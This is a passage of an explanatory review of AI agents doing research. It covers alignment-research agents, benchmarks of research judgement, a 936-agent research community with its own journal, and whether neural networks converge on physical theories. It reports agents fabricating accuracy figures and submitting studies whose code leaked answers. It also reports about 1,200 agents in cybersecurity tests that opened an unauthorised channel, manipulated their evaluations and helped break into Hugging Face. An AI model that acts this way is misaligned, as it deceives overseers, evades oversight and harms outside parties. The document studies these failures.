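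Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The team implemented each person's idea as written and scored it, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could improve the next one. The agents' figure for each failure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates it. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. If they tested methods at a steady rate over the 48 hours, this took about 20 attempts.

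One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference look larger than it was. For deception, it shows 85% for the agents and 20% for the human researchers. The 85% is the agents' best result, averaged over several runs, while the 20% is the average for six people's untested proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. A fairer test would give people the same chance to revise, or compare their proposals with the agents' first attempts.

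Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so agents may not need an expert to choose their starting point on problems like these. They still depended on human ideas, however, because agents in both groups had read the same literature.

That literature strongly influenced what the agents tried. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. This fits King's concern that systems trained on the existing literature will conform to it. But on two other failures, the agents switched to a different technique when it worked better. When the researchers accepted only methods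 that another model judged novel, the agents scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audit, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

### How well AI judges research

Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Researchers choosing a project often have no such score and have to judge a written proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could judge proposals for AI safety research.

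A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them on a five-point scale. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Before the discussion, they agreed on about 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons where the researchers were confident after discussion and their ratings differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs of proposals, on which researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

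In 60% of the pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred. Most other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The 60% score is weak evidence of judgement, since someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in 25, and testing several models made it more likely that one would reach that score by luck.

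These scores measure agreement with people who had discussed the proposals with each other, which the models could not do. They do not show which proposals would have led to better research. The 77% is also not typical of human judgement, because Baig and colleagues selected cases on which people agreed.

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight machine-learning problems and measured how well they designed experiments and used the results. A separate agent wrote the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' scores with less than half the computing time, although the uncertainty was large. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score by late November. He suspects that the benchmark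 mainly measures experimental design and that leaked information may have raised Astra's score.

There is a similar divide in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models proposed broad directions similar to the researchers', but their specific approaches were much less similar. As with *TASTE*, a low score shows that a model's choices differ from people's, not necessarily that they are worse. AI systems with a good but unfamiliar sense of what to study would do badly on both tests.

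## A society of 936 research agents

From August to November 2026, 936 AI agents shared an archive of research papers, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Unlike Anthropic's alignment agents, which all tried to raise scores that people had defined, they worked on many different questions and had no common score. This makes the experiment the closest thing so far to a scientific community of AI systems. Two smaller projects came before it.

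### The forerunners

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave agents their own preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. They asked the agents to raise a small language model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by finding better ways to prompt it. The agents wrote 40 papers in a row, reading five of their earlier papers before each new one. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the agents could not read their earlier papers, accuracy stalled at 73.8%, which is 22 fewer correct answers than when they could.

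Three laboratories that worked in parallel and shared the archive reached 79.8%, or eight more correct answers than the single laboratory. They wrote 120 papers and cost three times as much, but they reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. The agents kept whichever method did best on the same 500 problems, so some of these gains were probably luck. But the single laboratory's best method also helped on three other sets of questions, so luck doesn't explain all of the gains.

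Some of the papers contained invented results. When a program crashed, the agents' repair tool sometimes deleted essential code or made the program print a plausible but made-up accuracy. Schmidgall and Moor therefore checked the code and output by hand before reporting any figure. They judged that the best methods were mostly variations on existing ones.

In October 2025, AI systems were the lead authors and the first reviewers at a conference called Agents4Science. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that it received 253 complete submissions. Three language models scored all of them, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. On a six-point scale, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2. On the papers that experts also read, GPT-5's scores differed from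 the expert's by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only their good results.

An automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. Papers whose authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. One reviewer said the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. Silvia Terragni disagreed. She co-authored one of the three top papers, and ChatGPT had proposed the idea for it.

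### Thirty-five laboratories

Samuel Schmidgall also led the 2026 study, *A Society of AI Scientists*, with Rehaan Ahmad of alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing papers. The study grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, according to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). People in each laboratory provided the hardware, budget and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

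In twelve weeks the agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had opened themselves. Their subjects ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies, as Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in *936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months*, an article in Hebrew. Most of the experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so it was practical for other agents to rerun the work.

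The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. That is about 2,000 numbers per study, far more than a human reader would check. The ledger is a large-scale example of the kind of provenance record that Mo and others had proposed. It can be used to check that a number in a paper matches a file, but not that the program that wrote the file measured what the paper claims.

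### Where the practices came from

Some of the community's practices began among the agents, while others probably came from the people who ran the experiment.

| Practice | Origin | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for negative results | Unclear | Agents cited negative results as often as positive ones |
| Ledger of numbers and output files | Probably a condition of taking part | Agents could recompute one another's headline findings |
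| Public self-correction | Agents | In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all |
| Journal of Agent Research | Agents in one laboratory, in the final week | 1,408 reviews for $52.65 |

Maier lists the treatment of negative results among the habits that arose without being imposed, and does not say who introduced equal credit for them. But agents began citing negative results equally only after those results earned equal credit, so the habit was probably in part a response to an incentive. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which suggests that the agents were willing to publish failures, though many of their hypotheses may also have been poor.

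Language models do not seem to favour negative findings by default. In a survey reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that something has no effect, unless the prompt asked for one. In 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, claims of no effect also became much rarer after the release of ChatGPT. Proposing a null hypothesis is different from reporting a null result, but the contrast with the 936 agents suggests that the credit rule made a difference.

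Agents also audited published studies by recomputing the main findings from the saved files, and they got the same result for every claim they tested. In King's terms, this shows that the results were repeatable, but not that they were reproducible. If a program had access to the answers to its test, recomputing its score from the saved files would give the same inflated score.

### A journal that read the code

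At first, the Journal of Agent Research used a panel of AI referees that saw only the text of each submission, at a cost of about four cents per review. The panel stopped when the credits that paid for it became unavailable, and the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead.

Within 15 minutes, the editor had found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in all three studies. The program that one study used to verify its answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover. The third study's code replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result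 was no longer statistically significant.

The referees who read only the text did much worse. The journal tested them on 16 flawed drafts and on corrected versions that stated the limitation. They raised the right objection to 11 of the flawed drafts, but also to 10 of the corrected ones. If half of a journal's submissions had such a flaw, an objection from these referees would raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to only 52%. The editor concluded that they "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". This agrees with the earlier finding that an auditor of automated papers did little better than chance until it saw the logs and code.

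A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' comments into scripts and ran them on the data that the agents had deposited. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees had often identified a real problem, but neither they nor a reader could tell which major criticisms mattered until someone ran the test. Any other agent can also rerun the script. The result still depends on how well the editor translated the comment, since a script can apply an unreasonable test.

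AI systems can be much better at finding errors than these referees were. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors language models found in studies of public policy. The first reasoning models found about 30% of them, and the best model in July 2026 found 99% on the part of the benchmark where each paper had one error. The journal's reviews cost four cents each, so it was probably using much weaker models. But the referees' main fault was that they also objected to sound papers, which the share of errors found does not measure. The study measured false alarms separately, using an older model than the one that found 99%.

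### Results that the agents misread

The agents were better at checking numbers than at interpreting them. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect.

This is a common mistake among people too. Suppose a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65%, and an agent compares 100 answers from each version. At the usual significance threshold, the agent would miss the improvement about nine times in ten. It could then correctly report that it found no significant difference, but it would be wrong to conclude that the method does not work. The community rewarded negative results but apparently did not follow King's recommendation to check whether the experiments were sensitive enough, so its archive may contain several hundred overconfident claims that something does not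 work. Later agents might avoid ideas that deserved another try.

Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, and interpreted them as a "collapse" in an AI system's ability to improve itself. A control that did not depend on the theory, like those the agents in Tokyo used, would probably have exposed the fault.

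### Shared blind spots

Many of the agents ran on the same families of models and overlooked the same problems, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reviewers.

Using different models helps to a limited extent. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, review 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as two or three human reviewers would, but all eight missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had identified. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings became more similar but did not get closer to the human ratings.

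Wei and colleagues also asked nine AI systems to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. If each system disagreed with the conference a quarter of the time and their decisions were independent, all nine would disagree with it on about four papers in a million.

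Conference decisions are noisy, and nine good judges would all disagree with a bad decision, so some of this unanimity is not a fault. Seeing the human reviews would bring the systems closer to the outcome anyway, because the conference had used those reviews to decide. The reviews that missed a third or more of the weaknesses are better evidence of a shared blind spot, though Wei and colleagues gave the models no credit for valid problems that only the models had noticed.

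### Rigour and new ideas

Ahmad, Schmidgall and their colleagues matched 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models, which were not told who had written the texts, rated them on a ten-point scale. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for how well their claims matched the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's.

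The ratings only weakly support that. The two judges saw only the text, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the same study failed a simple check with scrambled text. A paper that discusses its limitations at length may look rigorous even if its code is unsound. The agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions, so either the journal was too strict or the Gemini models were too generous. The overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating findings. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

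The agents' biggest subject was continual learning, which is about training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. A comparison of research on this subject shows a much larger difference in novelty.

| | Agent studies (125) | Human papers (166) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

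Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

The table exaggerates the difference in ability. All the human papers had been accepted by leading conferences, which favour new methods, while the agents' studies had not gone through such selection. A fairer comparison would include human papers that those conferences rejected. But selection seems unlikely to explain a gap of 70 percentage points, and a year earlier Bianchi and colleagues had heard similar complaints from people who had worked with AI authors.

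The agents also built on one another's work less than the size of the archive might suggest. Citation chains, in which one study cites a second that cites a third, were no longer than random citation would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) cites formal models of human science in which more communication can make a community settle on an answer too soon.

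This is consistent with the AgentRxiv results, where sharing helped. Those agents were all trying to raise one score, so improving the current best method was a sensible strategy. That strategy works poorly when the early leader has a mediocre idea, or when nobody yet knows which question to ask. The models may add to the problem, since Evans found that those without explicit reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas, although reasoning models explored more widely.

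### Borrowed norms

The journal's code checks come close to being a scientific rule that the agents developed themselves. Without being told to, the editor tried a different check, reading the code, and found serious flaws in all three papers. A guest editor went further by turning criticisms into tests and running them. For this to count as a shared method, other agents would also have had to adopt the check because it worked better. One agent audited its own paper after the warning, but the journal existed for only the last week of the experiment, too little time to tell whether the practice would spread.

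Almost everything the agents did has a human precedent. Journals, referees, public corrections and code review all appear in the texts from which language models learn, so the agents may have copied these norms. The norms could still be the agents' own, because human scientists also learn their norms from other people. A doctoral student who learned from her supervisor to publish corrections has made that norm her own if she follows it when nobody is watching and can see when it should change.

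It is harder to show that the norms belonged to the community. Two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so the 20 agents that corrected themselves may all have been showing the same disposition, which a company had encouraged in training. Researchers could test this by running the same agents alone and in a group. If the agents corrected themselves equally often when alone, the habit would come from their training. If they did so more often after seeing others do it, the habit would be spreading between agents, as a norm does.

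Agents can develop conventions that people neither wrote nor wanted. Törnberg describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. They also organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Their conventions were for cooperating rather than finding the truth, but they show that the conventions agents develop need not resemble the norms of good science.

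### Records for agents to share

Several researchers have proposed shared records for agents. Jixiang Luo (2026), in *XScientist*, argues that it is hard to resume someone else's research from a finished paper, because the paper omits the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. His format imitates Git, the software programmers use to track versions of their code, and stores every hypothesis, experiment, claim and review as a separate object. A correction adds a new object and leaves the old one in place, so another agent can return to any recorded experiment and continue from there.

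Luo recorded 20 small experiments on a public breast cancer dataset and damaged six copies of each record, for example by changing a result or deleting the code. XScientist's combined checks rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted all 20 intact ones. Ordinary Git did just as well. But XScientist reported what was wrong, such as an experiment listed as its own ancestor, while Git reported only which file had changed. Luo did not test whether this helps a reviewer. The checks also cannot detect an internally consistent false history, and they would have accepted a faithful record of the study with leaked answers.

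*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) focuses more on recording arguments. Members of a community, usually agents, publish arguments to a history that nobody can alter. Each argument must include its claim, the conditions under which the claim holds, its purpose and the author's verdict. Its author can cite something as evidence only if someone has explicitly offered it as evidence or it is the main claim of an earlier argument. The author should list as assumptions any essential claims that lack evidence and that others might dispute, but can leave out what the community already accepts.

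In Pratt's invented example, a study finds that four lung cancer cell lines stop growing when they lose a certain protein, and its authors conclude that this kind of cancer generally depends on the protein. An agent records the measurements and the conclusion separately and notes that both come from one study. A later reader is then less likely to count them as two independent confirmations.

King's scientific memory would give each hypothesis a probability, whereas Symposium records only who argued what and when, and leaves readers to judge. Symposium could help with misread null results, because it has a field where an agent can state in advance what finding would count against its claim. But that field is optional, and most of the required fields accept any text, so an agent can fill them in badly. Pratt provides working software, but tests with researchers are still to come.

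### Institutions for agents

Törnberg considers the community's rules as well as its records. He derives seven principles from research on human institutions. They cover contributing to shared work, holding editors to account, separating different kinds of judgement, keeping reviewers independent, correcting errors, leaving the goals to people and revising the rules when they fail. For example, a journal would judge a finding's soundness separately from its importance, so that it could publish a sound negative result without claiming that it was important.

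He runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal that implements five of the principles. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes its rules. Agents earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. The journal draws its reviewers from different model families where possible and records every decision in a public log. GenRxiv, an archive for AI-generated research, instead makes a human author responsible for each paper, and that author promises to have checked it.

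The evidence from Wei and colleagues partly supports MoltJournal's approach. Mixed panels performed about as well as a small group of people, but they still shared large gaps. Models also moved closer together without becoming more accurate, which supports another of Törnberg's recommendations, that reviewers record their judgements before reading anyone else's. The 936-agent study suggests also giving reviewers the code and the means to run it.

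| Proposal | What agents would share | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| XScientist | A history of experiments, including failures | Detected all planted damage, as did ordinary Git; no independent users |
| Symposium | A permanent record of arguments and evidence | Working software and an invented example |
| Törnberg's principles | Rules for reviewing, editing and correcting | None reported; MoltJournal implements five of the seven |

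Törnberg acknowledges that principles from human institutions may not work for agents, which can be copied or replaced and may not care about their reputations. Requiring agents to review before publishing could produce thousands of superficial reviews. He proposes giving matched groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. One group might have to review other papers before publishing, while another reviews voluntarily. Researchers could then compare how many known errors each group finds in the same manuscripts. Such an experiment is hard to run on human scientists because two communities can't have the same members.

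## Whether separate AI systems arrive at the same theory

The 936 agents had human science to copy, but other AI systems learn from measurements or video and have no such example to follow. If several of these systems independently arrive at theories that physicists already use, people may still be able to understand machine science. People may struggle to understand any of the theories if each system arrives at a different one. The systems could also agree with one another on a theory that no person recognises. Agreement would mean little if the systems were copies of one model, as Anthropic's alignment agents were.

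### Two descriptions of a mass on a spring

Theories can differ and still make the same predictions. Physicists have two standard ways to describe a mass on a spring, and both start from its energy. A mass m moving at velocity v has kinetic energy ½mv². If the spring has stiffness k and the mass is a distance x from its resting position, the potential energy is ½kx².

The Lagrangian description subtracts the potential energy from the kinetic energy. The Hamiltonian description adds the two and uses momentum, p = mv, in place of velocity. Each has its own rule for turning its energy function into an equation of motion. In these rules, ∂H/∂x means the rate at which the Hamiltonian, H, changes when only x changes.

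| | Hamiltonian | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Energy function | H = p²/2m + ½kx² | L = ½mv² − ½kx² |
| Rule | dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x | d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x |
| Applied to the spring | v = p/m and dp/dt = −kx | d(mv)/dt = −kx |
| Acceleration a | a = −kx/m | a = −kx/m |

Suppose a 1 kg mass is attached to a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre, and someone pulls it 0.5 m to one side and lets go. H, the total energy, is 0.5 joules throughout the motion. L, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, rises from −0.5 joules at release to +0.5 joules when the mass passes the middle. Both descriptions give an initial acceleration of 2 metres per second squared towards the middle, and no measurement of the motion could favour one over the other.

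### Networks that learn mechanics

*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether neural networks trained on the same physics learn the same theory. Its "AI scientists" are small networks that predict motion. Unlike the research agents in the earlier cases, they don't choose questions or run experiments.

For each physical system, such as a spring or a pendulum, a network used an object's position and velocity to calculate a single number, S, which could serve as H or L. A fixed layer then calculated how S changes with position and velocity and combined the results into 172 candidate terms. A final layer predicted the acceleration as a weighted sum of those terms. Each physical system had its own function S, but all of them shared the final layer, so its weights acted as a general law of motion. Training adjusted the functions and the weights until the predictions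 matched simulated data, with a penalty for relying on many terms.

In the main comparisons, the researchers kept the design and data the same and varied only the random seed, which changed each network's initial weights.

A network trained on the spring alone predicted the motion well, but 42 of the 172 terms carried significant weight, although the correct answer (with mass and stiffness set to 1) is −x. Most of the 42 were the same term written in different ways. If S = x² + y² + xy, where y is the velocity, the second derivatives of S are all constants, so multiplying x by any of them gives another multiple of x.

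For each of 50 networks, Fu and colleagues recorded the values of all 172 terms on 512 data points and reduced them to the single combination that varied most. These combinations were strongly correlated in most pairs of networks, so they concluded that two AI scientists agree.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, according to the paper's appendix, that combination mostly corresponds to the true acceleration in the simpler systems. Two networks that both predict the acceleration correctly will therefore look alike on this measure, even if their theories differ.

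### What happened with more systems

In the more informative experiment, Fu and colleagues introduced the physical systems one at a time, starting with the spring and continuing with a pendulum, gravity, a spring at close to the speed of light, and two invented systems. They ran the experiment with 1,000 seeds.

As the list of systems grew, fewer networks stayed accurate throughout, and on average they relied on fewer terms. One network that the researchers followed closely went from 20 significant terms for the spring to 6, and by the fourth system it used nearly the same six or seven terms for every system. Some networks that had failed on an easy system recovered when they also had to explain a harder one, presumably because the extra data ruled out the wrong theory they had learned.

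The order in which the networks learned the systems also mattered. Networks that began with the spring kept terms that depended heavily on position, while those that began with harder systems gave more weight to other terms. So even among networks with the same design, a network's theory partly reflected what it had learned first.

To classify the theories, the researchers approximated each function S as a weighted sum of kinetic and potential energy. They called the theory Hamiltonian if the two weights had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. After training on the spring or the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks had Hamiltonian theories. From gravity onwards, they shifted towards the Lagrangian form.

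A second test measured how well the terms a network used could reproduce each of the standard formulas, with 1 being a perfect fit. For a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first, the fit was 0.97 for the Lagrangian and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. For the spring at near-light speeds, both fits were above 0.999, so the test barely distinguished between the two formulas.

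### How far the design favoured these theories

The study's design accounts for much of this result. Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics both derive motion from a single function, and every network had to do the same. The 172 terms included the ones that each formula needs. The sign test also had only two possible outcomes, so a network with some other theory would still have been classified as Hamiltonian or Lagrangian. Fu and colleagues note that many of the learned functions lay near the border between the two.

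The choice of coordinates favoured the Lagrangian, because the networks received velocities and Hamilton's equations need momentum. At near-light speeds, momentum is no longer mass times velocity. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates "forbid" the Hamiltonian form from predicting accurately, so they don't find the shift very surprising. But coordinates can't explain all of it, because the shift began with gravity, where the simulated object had a mass of 1 and its momentum equalled its velocity.

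Fu and colleagues suggest that, within their space of terms, there is no third description of classical mechanics. Their experiment can't establish that, because they didn't search for one systematically, but it does show that more varied data can eliminate theories that fit only a few cases. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, a 2026 paper, proposes a similar approach on a larger scale. It would train AI on many fields of physics at once, in the hope of forcing it to find shared principles that people can translate back into equations.

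### Variables that nobody could name

The networks in that experiment started with position and velocity, which people had already identified as the quantities that matter. Earlier, Chen, Huang and colleagues at Columbia University had a program identify the quantities itself, giving it only video of moving objects. Their paper, *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, came out in 2021 and appeared in a journal in 2022.

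State variables are the quantities that fully describe a system at a given moment. A swinging pendulum needs two, its angle and its angular velocity, while a single frame of the Columbia videos contained 49,152 numbers. A first network compressed two consecutive frames, since one frame can't show speed, and predicted the next two. The researchers then estimated how many independent variables the compressed data contained by measuring how quickly the number of neighbouring data points grows with distance. If the distance doubles, the number doubles along a line, quadruples on a surface and grows sixteenfold in four dimensions. A second network compressed the data further, into the estimated number of variables.

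A double pendulum needs four variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. The program estimated 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). The researchers rounded this to four, the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. Ordinary rounding would have given five, so the result depended partly on human knowledge of physics.

The four variables predicted the motion well. Two loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not match the other two to any velocity, energy or combination they tried. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones. Hod Lipson, one of the project's leaders, said he had always wondered whether intelligent aliens would have discovered the same laws of physics.

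Any set of state variables can be combined into a different set that works equally well. For example, a program could describe a pendulum by the sum and the difference of its angle and angular velocity, in suitable units. Neither number matches a textbook quantity, but together they contain the same information as the angle and angular velocity. The Columbia researchers trained another small network to recover the familiar quantities from their program's variables. For the double pendulum, it recovered each arm's angle to within about 10 degrees. The program had probably found known physics in unfamiliar coordinates, and nothing in its training favoured the familiar ones.

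### Attempts to make the variables readable

In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) later tried to make such variables more useful by requiring them to change smoothly over time. The original variables often jumped, which made them unsuitable for calculus. With smooth variables, the researchers could find a pendulum's resting position and turn it back into a picture, estimate the pendulum's natural frequency (5.16, against a true value of 5.43), and distinguish regular from chaotic motion in a double pendulum. They still regard these findings as starting points that people have to verify. But the work suggests that people can reason with a variable before they have a name for it, which is part of what de Regt and Dieks mean by understanding.

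*LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a method from Lipson's group, gets closer to the textbook answer of four variables for the double pendulum, with an estimate of 4.02. However, it selects its variables by how well they correlate with the known answers, so it can't select them this way for a system whose variables nobody knows. For videos of flames, Yu, Su and colleagues treated the earlier Columbia estimate of 24 variables as the truth and came close to it with 24.3. In the same comparison, the older approach itself gave only about 10. Agreement with another program's estimate is weak evidence that either estimate is right.

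*Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) presents a method that links each variable to features people can observe. In its example, a substance spreads out from a point. Existing methods can find an equation for how some variable Z changes but can't identify what Z represents. The new method also finds that Z multiplies the square of the distance from the centre, which identifies Z as the inverse of the variance, a standard measure of spread. People must supply the observable features, so the method may not help if they haven't thought of the important one.

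Large models don't seem to form compact variables on their own. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that the direction of an object's motion, which a physicist would describe with a single angle, was spread across tens of components inside the model. Changing the direction meant adjusting dozens of them.

### Agreement inside larger models

Larger models of matter show signs of convergence. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some had learned from chemical formulas written as text and others from the positions of atoms in space. One measure was whether two models treated the same structures as similar. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its internal representation resembled that of the best model.

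These models had different designs and training data, so the result is better evidence of convergence than a comparison of models that differ only in their random seeds. But on structures very different from their training data, nearly all of them produced representations that contained little information. By some measures, these representations were even more similar to each other, because they all lacked the same distinctions.

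Shared design can also produce agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models scored 0.86 for similarity before training and 0.61 after it, on a scale where 1 means identical. Even where training makes models more alike, they may not be converging on anything people would recognise. To address this, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, compared models' representations of galaxies with the physical quantities astronomers already use. Their results support only a weaker form of the idea that models converge on one description of reality.

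### Would aliens have our science?

Philosophers discussed this question long before anyone could test it on neural networks. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Nicholas Rescher argues that science is an interaction between nature and those who study it. Beings with different needs and senses would ask different questions and collect different data. An intelligent species in a dark ocean might know a great deal about currents and pressure and nothing about stars. Its concepts would grow out of that experience, and Rescher concludes that people could not expect to understand its science.

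He also denies that intelligent beings would inevitably develop science. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* makes a similar point about people, who spent thousands of years thinking about how the world works without focusing on experimental tests.

The usual argument for convergence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan supported, is that everyone lives in the same universe, so its laws and mathematics should lead all inquirers to the same conclusions. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, gave a more precise version. He argued that every intelligence has limited time and materials, so it will try simple ideas first, and very few simple ideas work. He and a student had examined the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most stopped, erased their data or got stuck in a loop, and the few that did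 anything interesting all counted. Minsky also argued that arithmetic has no close alternatives. If someone tries to remove the number 4 and repair the damage, they end up with ordinary arithmetic under different names.

Minsky conceded that his argument might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development. The experiments suggest that it also depends on a search that favours simplicity. Fu and colleagues' networks moved towards fewer terms as they had to explain more, as he would expect. But the Columbia program had nothing to make it favour one set of four variables over another, and it found a new set every time. Krenn and Champion point out that people look for simple models because their memory and speed of calculation are limited. A system with far more of both could do well with a theory too complicated for any person to use.

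Rescher's argument applies less well to today's research agents than to aliens, because the agents inherit human concepts. It applies better to systems that learn directly from instruments, whose data may be nothing like what people see or hear. The world these systems share seems to limit which predictions succeed much more than it limits which variables they use to make them.

### Searching for the rules of science

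AI systems might also differ in how they do research, especially if they found their own rules by searching in simulated worlds, as Krenn and Champion propose. Their proposal starts from philosophers' attempts to state rules for research, such as Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their theories.

Researchers can test a rule of scientific method in a simulated world because the world's designer knows its true laws. Suppose 5% of measurements in such a world are wrong. If a system abandons a theory after a single contrary result, a true theory will survive 20 independent tests only 36% of the time. If the system instead repeats any contrary measurement and abandons the theory only when the second result is also contrary, a true theory will survive 95% of the time, and the 20 tests will require about one extra measurement on average. In a world without errors, the repeats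 would be unnecessary. A search that compared many such policies might find a useful rule that no philosopher had proposed.

A policy could game its score in several ways. If the score counts correct discoveries, a policy can choose easy questions. If it rewards fitting the data, a policy can propose theories so flexible that they fit anything. Some tricks would be harder to notice. For example, if the designers write a short equation for every simulated world, a policy that always guesses short equations would do well, even in new worlds by the same designers, but would fail on a living cell. Real experiments and worlds built by different teams would help to expose this.

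Krenn and Champion take their reason for keeping a varied set of policies from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that science benefits from many methods. If every AI system adopted the top-scoring policy, they would all neglect the same questions.

The score would also affect whether people could understand the results. A score that rewarded policies for recovering the designers' equations would itself make the systems converge on human theories. If it rewarded only prediction, the systems might use variables like those in the Columbia experiment. Krenn and Champion ask whether researchers could find a measure of understanding that a computer can calculate and maximise. They don't yet have one, but such a measure could form part of the score.

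## Gravitational-wave detectors that can be checked but not explained

Since 2023, a search program has found more than 50 layouts for gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than the best human design. Mario Krenn developed the program with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology. Physicists can calculate how well each layout would work, but they have found it hard to explain why.

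### What the detectors measure

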